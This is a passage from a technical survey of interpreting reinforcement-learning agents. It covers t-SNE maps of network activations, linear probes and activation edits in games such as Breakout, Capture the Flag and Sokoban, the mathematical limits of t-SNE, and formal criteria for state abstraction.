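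The agent had not learned what divers are for. It never collected more than two, and neither seeing a diver nor having one on board raised its estimate of the state's value. The game awards points for divers only when the player surfaces with six, and DQN's training clips every reward to between −1 and 1, so the agent can't tell how large the bonus is. This helps explain why the agent scored about 5,000 points, while human experts score about 100,000. Zahavy and colleagues thought the agent sometimes mistook divers for enemies, because a saliency map showed it responding to a diver before shooting it. Atrey and colleagues noted that such a claim can hardly be tested. The value estimates are better evidence, since anyone can compare them in states with and without divers.

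In Pacman, the states clustered by the number of bricks left to eat. The agent regularly collected the four bonus bricks in the same order, bottom left first, then top right, bottom right and top left, and a histogram of collection times confirmed this. Another cluster showed the agent hiding from the ghosts in a corner. When a bonus box worth 100 points was on screen, the estimated values were lower than expected, which Zahavy and colleagues again traced to the cut in rewards.

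Zahavy and colleagues found two further problems that affected several games. At the start of a game, some of the frames in DQN's input are still blank. These opening states sat in isolated spots on the map and had wrong value estimates, so the researchers suggested replacing the blank frames with copies of the first frame. Saliency maps also showed that the networks responded to the displayed score. In Breakout, the second wall of bricks differs from the first only in the score on screen, and the best agents of the time earned about 450 of the 896 available points, little more than the first wall is worth. The researchers suspected that reliance on the score was to blame and proposed training an agent with the score hidden.

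The method worked well for finding faults, but it needed new code for every game, and an analyst could find only the distinctions that someone had thought to extract. Zahavy and colleagues also developed an automatic alternative, the semi-aggregated Markov decision process, which turns clusters into the nodes of a graph.

### Checking a map with probes

An Atari game shows much the same scenery every time, so states may lie together on the map simply because their pictures match. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Capture the Flag, in which two teams try to steal each other's flag, in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Matching pictures are a less plausible explanation for these agents, because the walls, bases and flags are in new places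 in every match.

*Capture the Flag*, a 2019 post on DeepMind's website by Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, maps the network's recurrent state, the numbers it carries from one moment to the next. The agents need this memory because each sees only the view in front of it. The post colours each point by a combination of game conditions, such as who held the flags, what kind of room the agent was in and whether it was waiting to re-enter the game. Points of the same colour form clusters, which the post takes as a sign that the agent represents similar situations in similar ways.

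They did not rely on the picture alone. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game and asked them about the past, the present and the future, which gave 200 features, including "Do I have the flag?" and "Will I be in the opponent's base soon?" For each feature they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to work out the answer from the recurrent state $h$:

$$P(\text{yes} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

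Here $w$ and $b$ are the weights the probe learns. The researchers used 4.5 million game situations and tested each probe on matches not used to train it. They measured how often the probe gave a higher score to a random "yes" case than to a random "no" case, so guessing earns 50%. When the question was whether both flags were away from their bases, the probe scored 91%, compared with 70% for a probe of an agent trained by a simpler method.

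Probes suit this purpose better than the map because they use the full recurrent state, avoiding any distortion from projecting it into two dimensions, and because they give a number that can be compared between agents. When Jaderberg and colleagues repeated the test during training, they found that the agent learned about its own base first, then about the opponent's base and picking up the flag, and only later about tagging opponents and its teammate's situation. They also found a single unit that was active only when the agent's teammate held the flag. After 45,000 games this information was spread over many units, and by about 200,000 games one unit carried it.

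A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but the agent may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to alter the information and watch the agent's behaviour, as Bush and colleagues did with their Sokoban agent.

### Comparing good, poor and broken policies

A t-SNE map is easier to judge next to maps of agents with known faults. Luo, Green and colleagues (2018) made this comparison in *Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development*, using a simulated drone that collects cubes by moving left, forward or right. They trained one policy until it collected almost every cube and stopped training another before it had learned anything. A third, which they called broken, moved only forward and right and ignored cubes on the left. They arranged the drone's camera images with t-SNE and tinted each one according to the action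 taken.

On the good policy's map, images with the same tint were mostly grouped together. On the poor policy's map, the tints were scattered throughout, and the broken policy's map had no "left" images. Luo and colleagues traced the missing "left" images to a learning rate that was too high. After the drone had some early success going forward and right, large updates almost eliminated the option of going left. To fix this, they lowered the rate.

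The comparison shows that these policies can be told apart by their maps, but it doesn't show that a map is necessary. A count of actions would reveal that the drone never turns left. The poor policy chose each action about equally often whatever the camera showed, so its tints would have been scattered however the images were arranged. The good policy's map adds the most, because it shows which views lead to which action. Luo and colleagues warn that even a good policy may not produce neat groups if it chooses its actions partly at random, as theirs did.

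### A map learned during training

Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, object to these uses of t-SNE because the layout is unstable, people have to find and label the clusters by hand, and Atari's fixed scenes make it hard to tell whether a network groups states by meaning or by appearance. They replace t-SNE with a small neural network that learns to draw the map while the agent learns to play. They tested it on four Procgen games (CoinRun, Ninja, FruitBot and Jumper), in which every level is newly generated.

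The mapping network $g$ has a layer of 128 units followed by a layer of two, whose outputs are the map coordinates. It takes in the features $f(s)$ that the agent's own network computes from a state $s$. As in t-SNE, the training compares similarities between pairs of states:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{d(i,j)}{\sum_{k \neq l} d(k,l)}, \qquad d(m,n) = \left(1 + \frac{\lVert f(s_m) - f(s_n)\rVert^2}{\alpha}\right)^{-\frac{\alpha+1}{2}}$$

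The map similarities $q_{ij}$ use the same formula with $g(f(s))$ in place of $f(s)$. Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha = 20$ for both, which makes the curve close to a Gaussian. They chose the same curve on both sides to preserve the original distances, and so gave up the slower-falling curve that t-SNE uses against crowding. The loss for the map is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FDR}} = -\sum_i\sum_j p_{ij}\log q_{ij}$$

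where FDR stands for feature dimensionality reduction. With fixed features, minimising this is the same as minimising t-SNE's cost. But here the features are still changing, and the loss equals t-SNE's cost plus the entropy of the $p_{ij}$, so it also rewards features whose similarities are concentrated in a few close pairs.

A second component finds the clusters. It keeps a codebook of eight points on the map and assigns each state to the nearest, a technique known as vector quantisation. Its loss pulls the nearest codebook point $e$ towards the state's position:

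$$\mathcal{L}'_{\text{VQ}} = \lVert \mathrm{sg}[g(f(s))] - e\rVert^2$$

The operator $\mathrm{sg}$, short for "stop gradient", treats the state's position as fixed, so this loss moves only the codebook point. The full training loss adds both terms to the agent's usual one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DRL}} + c\,(500\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{FDR}} + \mathcal{L}'_{\text{VQ}}), \qquad c = \min\left(\frac{\text{mean score}}{0.8 \times \text{highest score}},\, 1\right)$$

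The factor $c$ keeps the new terms weak until the agent plays reasonably well, because its features have little structure early in training.

To test stability, Zhang and colleagues collected nearly 25,000 CoinRun states and plotted them on both a t-SNE map and a learned map. The t-SNE layout changed drastically when they removed half the states, and it changed again with a new random seed. On the learned map, the remaining points necessarily stayed exactly where they were, because a trained network always gives the same output for the same input. These fixed positions let an analyst label a region once and place new states on the same map later. A harder test would be to retrain the agent from scratch and see whether the same clusters come back.

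Zhang and colleagues also want to show that reinforcement learning groups states by meaning without outside help, but their design makes this hard to show. The new losses reshape the agent's features, and the policy receives the cluster number as an extra input. When they applied t-SNE to an ordinary agent, trained without the module, they saw no clear clusters, so at least some of the grouping seems to come from the module. The modified agent's scores stayed close to the ordinary agent's, but the map describes the modified agent and cannot explain an already trained network.

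Better evidence that the clusters reflect more than appearance comes from Zhang and colleagues, who compared trained and untrained networks on 50,000 states. They measured how far each screen was, pixel by pixel, from the average screen of its cluster. Training raised this distance in all three games they measured, from 87.6 to 141.5 in Ninja and from 77.1 to 100.0 in FruitBot, but only from 104.6 to 110.3 in Jumper. So the trained networks put more varied screens into the same cluster. In Jumper, where the agent looks for a carrot with the help of a radar, they erased the carrot from a screen in the "touching the carrot" cluster. The screen stayed in that cluster, which suggests that the radar reading had put it there. In Ninja, the cluster for approaching the final mushroom seemed to depend on the wall at the right-hand edge. In one episode with a wall but no mushroom in view, the agent's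 states stayed in that cluster while it paced back and forth on a ledge.

Finally, 15 people each watched video clips, sorted by cluster, from two of three games and rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows mean scores with standard errors.

| Statement | Jumper | FruitBot | Ninja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips in a cluster show the same skill | 4.24 ± 0.15 | 4.10 ± 0.11 | 4.30 ± 0.15 |
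| Clips match the written description | 4.36 ± 0.16 | 4.16 ± 0.11 | 4.20 ± 0.17 |
| The skills help in understanding the game and the AI's decisions | 4.50 ± 0.22 | 4.10 ± 0.18 | 4.20 ± 0.20 |

The scores show that people found the clusters coherent and the descriptions fitting. They are weaker evidence that people understood the agent, because the evaluators neither predicted what it would do nor rated clusters from another method for comparison. The module sorts the states, but someone still has to watch the clips and name the skill. Some clusters had two descriptions. One in Ninja covers both walking from the far left to the usual starting point for a high jump and crossing the first platform to jump to the next ledge when there is no higher one to reach.

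## What a cluster on a t-SNE map does and does not show

An analyst who finds a cluster of tunnel-digging screens on a map of Breakout usually wants to conclude something about the policy. That conclusion depends on a chain of claims:

1. The map shows separate clusters.
2. The activations therefore form separate clusters.
3. The network therefore distinguishes the situations that people see in those clusters.
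4. The policy therefore uses the distinction when it chooses actions.

Any of these steps can fail even if the claims before it are true, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

### From the map to the activations

Linderman and Steinerberger (2019) and Arora and colleagues (2018) proved that t-SNE will draw separate clusters if the data form round, well-separated clusters. But an analyst needs to infer the structure of the data from the map. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proved several negative results about this inference.

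The main ones follow from a property of the neighbour probabilities. Suppose a state has two neighbours, at squared distances of 1 and 9, and that $2\sigma_i^2 = 8$. The nearer neighbour's probability is

$$\frac{e^{-1/8}}{e^{-1/8} + e^{-9/8}} = 0.73$$

and the other's is 0.27. Now add 100 to both squared distances, so that they become 101 and 109. Every term gains the same factor, $e^{-100/8}$, which cancels:

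$$\frac{e^{-101/8}}{e^{-101/8} + e^{-109/8}} = \frac{e^{-100/8}\,e^{-1/8}}{e^{-100/8}\left(e^{-1/8} + e^{-9/8}\right)} = 0.73$$

The perplexity also stays the same, so the algorithm chooses the same width. But the farther neighbour, which was three times as far away as the nearer one, is now only 4% farther away (10.44 against 10.05).

Such a shift is always possible with real points. If each point moves $\sqrt{50}$ along a new axis of its own, every squared distance grows by 50 + 50 = 100. In the four-item task, states 0000 and 0100 have identical action values, while 0111 is the state farthest from 0000, at a squared distance of 38. After the shift, 0000 is 10 from 0100 and 11.7 from 0111, but t-SNE produces the same maps as before.

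Bergam and colleagues turn this into a theorem about "impostor" datasets. They measure clustering with the silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance $a$ to its own cluster with its average distance $b$ to the nearest other cluster:

$$S = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

A score near 1 means the clusters are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means they are hardly separated. For any clustered dataset and any fraction $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, there is an impostor dataset whose average score is $\epsilon$ times the original's, yet t-SNE can produce exactly the same maps from both at every perplexity. An impostor built for a genetics dataset of 2,638 cells had a map almost indistinguishable from the original's. The impostor keeps the order of the distances, so each point still has the same nearest neighbour, but the map does not show how much nearer that neighbour is than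 the other points.

The theorem doesn't show that any particular map of an agent is misleading. An impostor may need as many as $n-1$ dimensions for $n$ points, and Zahavy and colleagues had only 512 activations for each of 120,000 states. They also reduced the activations with principal component analysis (PCA), which breaks the exact cancellation. But when Bergam and colleagues tested this on 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, they still found similar maps for datasets with very different cluster strengths. The same property also makes t-SNE robust to independent noise in many dimensions, which adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. An analyst can avoid the problem by computing the silhouette score on the original activations.

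### Unstable maps, hidden clusters and hidden outliers

Small changes to the data can also produce a completely different map. Bergam and colleagues proved that for any two maps t-SNE could produce from the same number of points, there are two datasets that lead to those maps and whose squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. The proof adds a large constant to the squared distances behind each map and rescales them, until both datasets are close to a regular simplex, in which all points are equally far apart. In an experiment with 200 points, changes of about 1% to such an arrangement produced strikingly different maps. Points in high-dimensional data are often nearly equally far apart.

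A map can also split a group that belongs together. Zhang and colleagues found that t-SNE scattered each of their learned clusters into many small islands. So the number of islands on a map is a poor guide to how many kinds of situation the network distinguishes.

t-SNE can also hide clusters that exist in the data. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated them correctly. When they added one point at the mean of the data, the two clusters vanished from the map. This happened because the middle of a high-dimensional cloud is usually empty. If many points are all at a squared distance of 1 from one another, their mean is at a squared distance of just under 1/2 from each of them. A point placed there becomes the nearest neighbour of every other point and takes much of the probability previously assigned to neighbours in the same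 cluster. In a less artificial test on 2,225 BBC news articles covering five topics, adding 220 points chosen to connect the groups halved the map's silhouette score.

The result weakens any argument based on a map without clusters, even though few analysts will sabotage their own data. For example, the lack of clear clusters on Zhang and colleagues' t-SNE map of an ordinary agent does not prove that the agent's activations had no clusters.

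Outliers are a more practical concern, because a safety engineer may be looking for rare, unusual states. Bergam and colleagues proved that on any map where t-SNE can settle, the gap between a single point and all the others is at most about 3.3 times the width of the others (counting that width as at least 1), however extreme the point was in the data. In practice the ratio rarely exceeded 0.2. Outliers end up close to other points because t-SNE makes each point's neighbour probabilities add up to 1, even if all its neighbours are very far away. With 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records with the ordinary ones, while PCA mostly kept them apart.

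### What no flat map can preserve

Some distortion is unavoidable whatever the algorithm. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, describe the data as a graph in which lines join neighbouring points. A map preserves the graph if, for some distance $r$,

$$u, v \text{ neighbours} \Rightarrow \rho(u,v) < r, \qquad u, v \text{ not neighbours} \Rightarrow \rho(u,v) \geq \alpha r$$

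where $\rho$ is distance on the map and $\alpha$ sets how strict the separation must be. At $\alpha = 1$, a reader could recover every neighbour relation by checking which points are less than $r$ apart.

A flat map fails when one state has many neighbours that are not neighbours of each other. If there are 100, the map must misplace most of them, because at most five points on a page can lie within $r$ of a centre while staying more than $r$ from one another. Snoeck and colleagues proved that for almost all graphs on $n$ points, the number of dimensions needed grows at least in proportion to $\log n$, even if the map need not be flat or Euclidean. In Euclidean space at $\alpha = 1$, it grows in proportion to $n$.

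A result that holds for "almost all graphs" need not hold for the states of a game, because a typical graph joins about half of all pairs of points at random, and game states are not connected that way. States along a single path, for example, fit easily in two dimensions. But for most graphs in which every point has the same small number of neighbours, the required dimension still grows with $n$, though more slowly.

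Snoeck and colleagues reconcile this with the positive guarantees by distinguishing local neighbourhoods from overall clusters. A map can show the right large groups while placing the wrong points next to each other inside them. Comparing large regions of a map is therefore a safer way to analyse an agent than clicking on one state and treating the dots around it as the most similar situations.

### Similar pictures or similar meaning

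Even if the silhouette score of the activations confirms that the clusters are real, they may reflect only what the screens look like, as Zhang and colleagues objected about maps of Atari games. Two Breakout screens with a tunnel in the same place call for the same strategy, but they also share most of their pixels. A network that had learned nothing about tunnels would likely give them similar activations, because similar inputs tend to produce similar outputs even in an untrained network.

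The four-item task shows which states can help distinguish clustering by appearance from clustering by action values. Suppose a state's four-digit code stands for its appearance. States 0000 and 0100 differ in one digit and have identical action values, so either explanation fits a cluster containing both. State 0111 looks more like 0011, which differs from it in one digit, than like 0010, which differs in two, but its action values are closer to those of 0010. Appearance alone could not explain a cluster that contained 0111 and 0010 but not 0011.

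Analysts can look for such cases by making a second map from the raw pixels or from an untrained copy of the network. If the same clusters appear there, training did not create them. Analysts can also use games whose scenery changes, as Zhang and colleagues did with Procgen. This rules out fixed backgrounds as the cause of a cluster, but not other shortcuts. For example, one of their clusters in the game Ninja seemed to depend on a wall rather than the mushroom beside it. That cluster did not come from matching whole pictures, but it did not capture the concept that its description suggested either.

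### Why a policy may ignore what its network encodes

A network can distinguish two situations internally without the difference affecting its actions. Imagine a network whose last layer has two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and which computes

$$Q(\text{left}) = h_1, \qquad Q(\text{right}) = -h_1$$

If $h_2$ is 10 when a diver is on board and 0 otherwise, the states form two separate clusters and a probe can detect the diver every time. But $h_2$ does not appear in either action value, so it has no effect on the policy.

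A DQN can have far more of these unused differences. It computes at most 18 action values, one for each Atari joystick action, as weighted sums of 512 activations. The activations can therefore change in at least 494 independent directions without altering any action value. t-SNE measures distance in all 512 dimensions and weights those directions the same as the others.

For clusters in this last layer, a direct check is possible. If $W$ is the matrix of output weights and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average activations of two clusters, then

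$$\Delta Q = W(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$$

is exactly the difference between their average action values. If it is close to zero, the network does not use the average difference between the clusters to choose its next action. In a recurrent network or an earlier layer, later computations can still draw on the information, so the test has to involve running the network.

Linear probes have the same limitation, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a probe can also succeed by detecting something merely correlated with the property of interest. Researchers guard against this with baselines, such as a probe trained on the raw observation or on random labels. When they edit activations to test whether a network uses the information, they compare the result with the effect of a random change of the same size.

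### Editing a Sokoban agent's plans

Bush and colleagues carried out both kinds of test on their Sokoban agent. Its network has three layers, each of which holds 32 numbers for every square of the 8 by 8 board. The researchers trained probes on these numbers to predict, for each square, from which direction the agent would next step onto it and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. The possible outputs were up, down, left, right and "never". After training on 3,000 episodes and testing on 1,000 others, these probes did far better than probes given only the board, so they were not simply picking up information already visible there.

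The researchers then designed levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short one. A probe has a vector $w_k$ for each answer $k$, and they added it to the activations $g$ at a square:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

They added the vector for "never" on squares of the short route and, at the start of the long route, the vector for the direction that leads along it. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels in which the agent itself had to walk the long route, and 200 in which it had to push a box along it. As a control, they made the same edits with vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

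| What the edit redirects | Layer | Success with trained probes | Success with random probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's path | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| The agent's path | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| The agent's path | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's path | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| A box's path | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| A box's path | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The control is needed because random vectors alone diverted the agent's own path about 30% of the time. Standard deviations across the five random probes were also more than 30 percentage points for the agent's path. Even so, the trained vectors worked much better in most rows, and after the edits the probes decoded a new plan that followed the long route. The result was weakest for the box's path at layer 1. Because the levels were handmade and the edits were repeated at every step, the experiment shows that the agent can act on these representations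 but does not measure how much they contribute to each ordinary move.

### When the edits fail or the network overrules itself

Agents that encode the same information do not always use it equally. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, trained agents on tasks with a hidden state that follows known rules. In one task, the agent chooses about half of the symbols in a sequence of 0s and 1s, the rest are random, and the agent earns a reward only if the sequence ends in 101. The hidden state is how much of that ending is already in place. Allchin edited the activations to represent a different state and checked whether the agent switched to the action expected for that state under the rules. Across five training runs, it did so in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits. In two of the runs, the targeted edits worked no better than random ones. So a probe's success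 with one agent doesn't establish that another agent trained in the same way uses the information.

The evidence is clearer for recurrent policies. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) describes agents that typically need about 250 steps to settle into good behaviour. It reports that starting an agent with the internal state it would eventually reach cut this to about 50 steps, and that scrambling the few dimensions the analysis had singled out brought it back to about 250.

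Negative results are harder to interpret. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examines networks that solve Sudoku and mazes. Removing the direction a probe used had about as little effect as removing a random direction, although larger changes to the internal state did have an effect. The network may ignore the information, or it may read it from somewhere else. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that removing a probe's direction need not erase the information, since the network may also encode it in other directions.

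Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, found a similar problem in language models that navigate a small grid. In 34.2% to 58.3% of states, depending on the model, a probe identified the best move while the model ranked a worse one higher. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had little reliable effect on the model's choice. The researchers then learned a different direction from how activations change when a square switches between free and blocked. Pushing along this direction shifted the choice more consistently. A failed edit can therefore mean that researchers edited the wrong direction.

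Even information that affects the output may not decide the action. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the chess network Leela, which learns from games against itself. They read off the move the network would choose at each layer, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the winning move but the final output was a different move. The network still represented the winning continuation, and disturbing that representation lowered the probability of the right move, but late layers shifted towards safer play. When the researchers steered the network against this preference, it found the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles. A map of the middle layers could group these positions by their winning moves and so mislead readers about what the network plays.

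### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Reviewers for ICML, the machine learning conference that accepted Zahavy and colleagues' paper, had already raised some of these doubts. Their published reviews include a complaint that interpretation was still largely manual and that related states could end up in several clusters. One reviewer wanted to see the proposed remedies implemented and tested. Another asked how the researchers knew that a jump between two regions of the map came from a change in the score, when an object had also vanished from the screen. Changing the score and the object separately would answer this, and Atrey and colleagues later made edits of that kind to test saliency maps.

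The reviewer who called the process manual also defended it as a useful tool, quicker than watching many replays. The defence is reasonable, because a distorted map can still suggest a correct hypothesis. Zahavy and colleagues' histogram of when their Pacman agent collected the bonus bricks would still be valid if the t-SNE map were wrong, and their Breakout agent's endless loop is visible in the game itself. Claims about what a network understands are harder to check independently of the map, and they need the controls and edits described above.

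An analyst who draws hypotheses from a map will also miss some, because t-SNE can place a rare state at the edge of an ordinary cluster, where the analyst will not think to investigate it. A simple way to find some of these rare states is to list the states whose original activations are farthest from their nearest neighbours.

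## State abstraction: when two states count as the same

A t-SNE map leaves the analyst to decide where one group of states ends and the next begins. A state abstraction replaces that judgement with an explicit rule. Formally, it is a function

$$\phi : S \to S_\phi$$

that assigns each original state $s$ to one abstract state $\phi(s)$. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of an agent walking down a wide, empty hallway to an exit at the far end. Its sideways position doesn't affect the best action, so all the squares in a row can form one abstract state. A hallway 5 squares wide and 20 long then has 20 abstract states instead of 100 original ones.

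An abstraction is finer than another if it separates every pair of states that the other separates, and coarser if the reverse holds. The finest abstraction gives every state its own group, and the coarsest puts all states in one group. Neither explains anything, so a useful abstraction has to lie between them.

### Criteria from finest to coarsest

In *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) organised earlier proposals under five criteria. Each criterion specifies what must be equal for two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ to share a group. In the four-item task, the eight unfinished states form 8, 5, 4 or 3 groups depending on the criterion, not counting one further group for the finished states.

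**Same rewards and transitions.** For every action $a$ and every group $g$,

$$R(s_1,a) = R(s_2,a), \qquad \sum_{s' \in g} P(s' \mid s_1,a) = \sum_{s' \in g} P(s' \mid s_2,a)$$

Under bisimulation, two states count as the same when each action earns the same reward in both and leads to each group of equivalent states with the same probability. According to *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023), Milner and Park introduced bisimulation around 1980 for systems without probabilities, and Givan and colleagues later added rewards.

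The definition is circular because whether two states match depends on how their successors are grouped. The solution is to group states by reward, then split groups until nothing changes. In the four-item task, making item 1 earns 0 in states 0011 and 0111, and everything else earns −1, so rewards alone give two groups. But making item 2 leads from 0011 to 0100 and changes nothing in 0111, so 0011 and 0111 must be separated. This split then forces splits among the preceding states. Making item 4 leads from 0010 to 0011 and from 0110 to 0111, so 0010 and 0110 must be separated, followed by 0001 and 0101, and finally 0000 and 0100. The result is eight groups of one state each.

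**Same action values.** With $Q^*$ for the action values under the best policy,

$$Q^*(s_1,a) = Q^*(s_2,a) \quad \text{for every action } a$$

Two states may now count as the same even if they lead to different places, as long as each action has the same value in both. In the four-item task, this gives five groups, one for each row of this table.

| States | Make 1 | Make 2 | Make 3 | Make 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
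| 0000, 0100 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −3 |
| 0001, 0101 | −3 | −3 | −2 | −3 |
| 0010, 0110 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| 0011 | 0 | −4 | −1 | −1 |
| 0111 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The last two rows are separate only because making item 2 wastes the ingredients in 0011 but not in 0111.

**Same best action and value.**

$$\arg\max_a Q^*(s_1,a) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s_2,a), \qquad V^*(s_1) = V^*(s_2)$$

The values of inferior actions no longer count, so 0011 and 0111 merge and four groups remain. Each group contains two states that differ only in item 2.

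**Same best action.**

$$\pi^*(s_1) = \pi^*(s_2)$$

This leaves three groups, because 0000 and 0100 now join 0010 and 0110. The agent makes item 4 in all four states, even though two have a value of −3 and the other two have a value of −1.

The fifth criterion requires equal action values under every policy, not just the best one. In strictness, it falls between bisimulation and "same action values", and it also gives eight groups here. For example, a policy that plays perfectly, except that it makes item 1 or item 2 at random when it has both ingredients, has a value of −2.5 in state 0011 but −1 in 0111. That difference carries back to the values of earlier states.

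Li and colleagues proved that each criterion implies the next coarser one. However, *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) found that two bisimilar states can have different action values under a policy that acts differently in their successors, even if those successors are bisimilar too. Bisimilar states are therefore guaranteed the same action values only under policies that treat bisimilar states alike, not under every policy.

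### What the groups preserve for learning

These criteria were meant to help agents learn faster by giving them fewer states to learn about. To plan with groups, one needs transition probabilities between them, and the usual choice is a weighted average over the states in each group:

$$P_\phi(g' \mid g, a) = \sum_{s \in g} w(s) \sum_{s' \in g'} P(s' \mid s,a), \qquad \sum_{s \in g} w(s) = 1$$

The rewards are averaged in the same way. Walsh, Li and Littman report in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* that planning with the groups gives a policy that is also best in the original task for every grouping criterion except "same best action".

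Planning can fail when states are grouped only by their best action. Suppose a corridor forks. The left branch leads to a room where opening a box earns 10. The right branch earns 1 on the way and leads to a room where opening a box earns 5. "Open the box" is the best action in both rooms, so they share a group. Because both branches lead to the same group, a planner takes the right one for the extra 1 and earns 6 instead of 10. The groups can still express the best policy, since the fork has a group of its own, but planning with them doesn't find it. Requiring equal values as well would put the two rooms in separate groups.

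Q-learning, a standard method that updates action values from experience, is guaranteed to settle on the right values under "same action values" and the finer criteria. Under "same best action and value", its values may never settle unless the agent explores with a fixed policy, although the actions it ranks highest are still the best. Under "same best action", it can settle on a suboptimal policy.

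Walsh and colleagues also compare the criteria on a grid world whose state includes a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour, much as the penalty for making item 2 depends on whether the agent already holds it. Under "same action values", the abstraction must keep the colour and both coordinates. Under "same best action and value", it must keep only the coordinates, and under "same best action", only the horizontal one. Planning with the horizontal coordinate alone gives a suboptimal policy.

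### Predicting the next action and the whole sequence

For explanation, the three-group version of the four-item task looks attractive because it is the smallest and always gives the right action. But it is a poor guide to what happens next, because its "make 4" group mixes states that lead to different second actions. The four-group version separates them, and its groups always follow one another in the same order:

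$$\{0000, 0100\} \xrightarrow{\text{make 4}} \{0001, 0101\} \xrightarrow{\text{make 3}} \{0010, 0110\} \xrightarrow{\text{make 4}} \{0011, 0111\} \xrightarrow{\text{make 1}} \text{finished}$$

Someone who knows the agent's current group can therefore predict every action until the end. Topin and Veloso found that explanations of single decisions lack this information.

In other tasks, two states can have the same best action and value but lead to different sequences of actions. For example, an agent might open a door and turn left to reach an exit, or open a similar door and turn right to reach an equally distant exit. In the four-item task, states with equal value lead to the same sequence because the value gives the number of steps left, and the agent can follow only one sequence for each number.

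### Why explanation needs only a Markov chain

A learner has to know what every action would do, including bad ones, because it has not yet decided between them. An explanation of a trained agent covers only the actions the agent takes. Topin and Veloso therefore build a Markov chain, a model that gives the probability of moving from each state to the next with no choice of action, instead of a full decision process. For an exact chain that also predicts actions, any two states in a group must satisfy

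$$\pi(s_1) = \pi(s_2), \qquad \sum_{s' \in g} P(s' \mid s_1,\pi(s_1)) = \sum_{s' \in g} P(s' \mid s_2,\pi(s_2)) \quad \text{for every group } g$$

This condition resembles bisimulation, but it compares the chosen actions instead of the rewards and ignores all other actions. In the four-item task, the coarsest grouping that meets the condition is the four-group version. Here $\pi$ is the agent's own policy, which may not be optimal. Groups built from the optimal policy $\pi^*$ would describe what a perfect agent does and could hide the agent's faults, which an explanation should reveal.

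Topin and Veloso use a looser condition: the probability that the agent takes a given action at a given future step should be about the same from every state in the group. If transitions are deterministic, this means the agent takes the same sequence of actions from each state. If transitions are random, the sequences can differ even when the condition holds. Suppose the agent takes the same first action from two states. From one state, it then goes left twice or right twice, with equal probability. From the other, it goes left then right or right then left, also with equal probability. Left and right are equally likely at each of these steps from both states, but no sequence is possible from both.

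### How grouping breaks the Markov property

The original states satisfy the Markov assumption, but groups of them may not, because what happens next can depend on earlier actions as well as the current group. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, show this with five states. From state 1, action $a$ leads to state 2a and action $b$ leads to state 2b. Taking $a$ next leads from 2a to state 3 with no reward, but from 2b to state 4 with a reward of 1. If 2a and 2b share a group, the probability that $a$ leads from that group to state 3 is 1 if the previous action was $a$ and 0 if it was $b$.

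The three-group version of the four-item task has the same problem. An agent that starts with nothing visits the "make 4" group twice, going on once to "make 3" and once to "make 1". A Markov chain fitted to this gives each move a probability of one half. Half the time it predicts the sequence 4, 1, which is impossible from an empty start, and it predicts the true sequence 4, 3, 4, 1 only a quarter of the time. The chain's average length is correct, at four actions, so checking the average length would not reveal the error. Zahavy and colleagues warn of this effect in their own aggregated models, where a cluster may contain more than one "real" state, which makes a nearly deterministic policy look random.

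Finer groups do not always help, as a comparison of all four versions shows.

| Groups | Exact for every action | Exact under the agent's policy | Predicts the whole action sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | no | no | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | no | no |

With five groups, making item 4 in the group {0010, 0110} leads to either 0011 or 0111, which are separate groups. A diagram would show this as a fork, even though the agent makes item 1 next in either case. Merging 0011 and 0111 removes the fork. The resulting four groups still don't form a full decision process, because making item 2 in {0011, 0111} sometimes sends the agent back to the beginning and sometimes changes nothing. This doesn't affect an explanation of the agent's behaviour, because the agent never makes item 2 there.

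When transitions are random, Topin and Veloso average their probabilities within each group and assume that the Markov property holds. They tested this on tasks with fifteen items by predicting the agent's actions several steps ahead. The predictions were consistently correct in deterministic tasks. In tasks where using an ingredient didn't always consume it, accuracy fell steadily but not sharply as the number of steps grew.

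### Groups of nearly equal states

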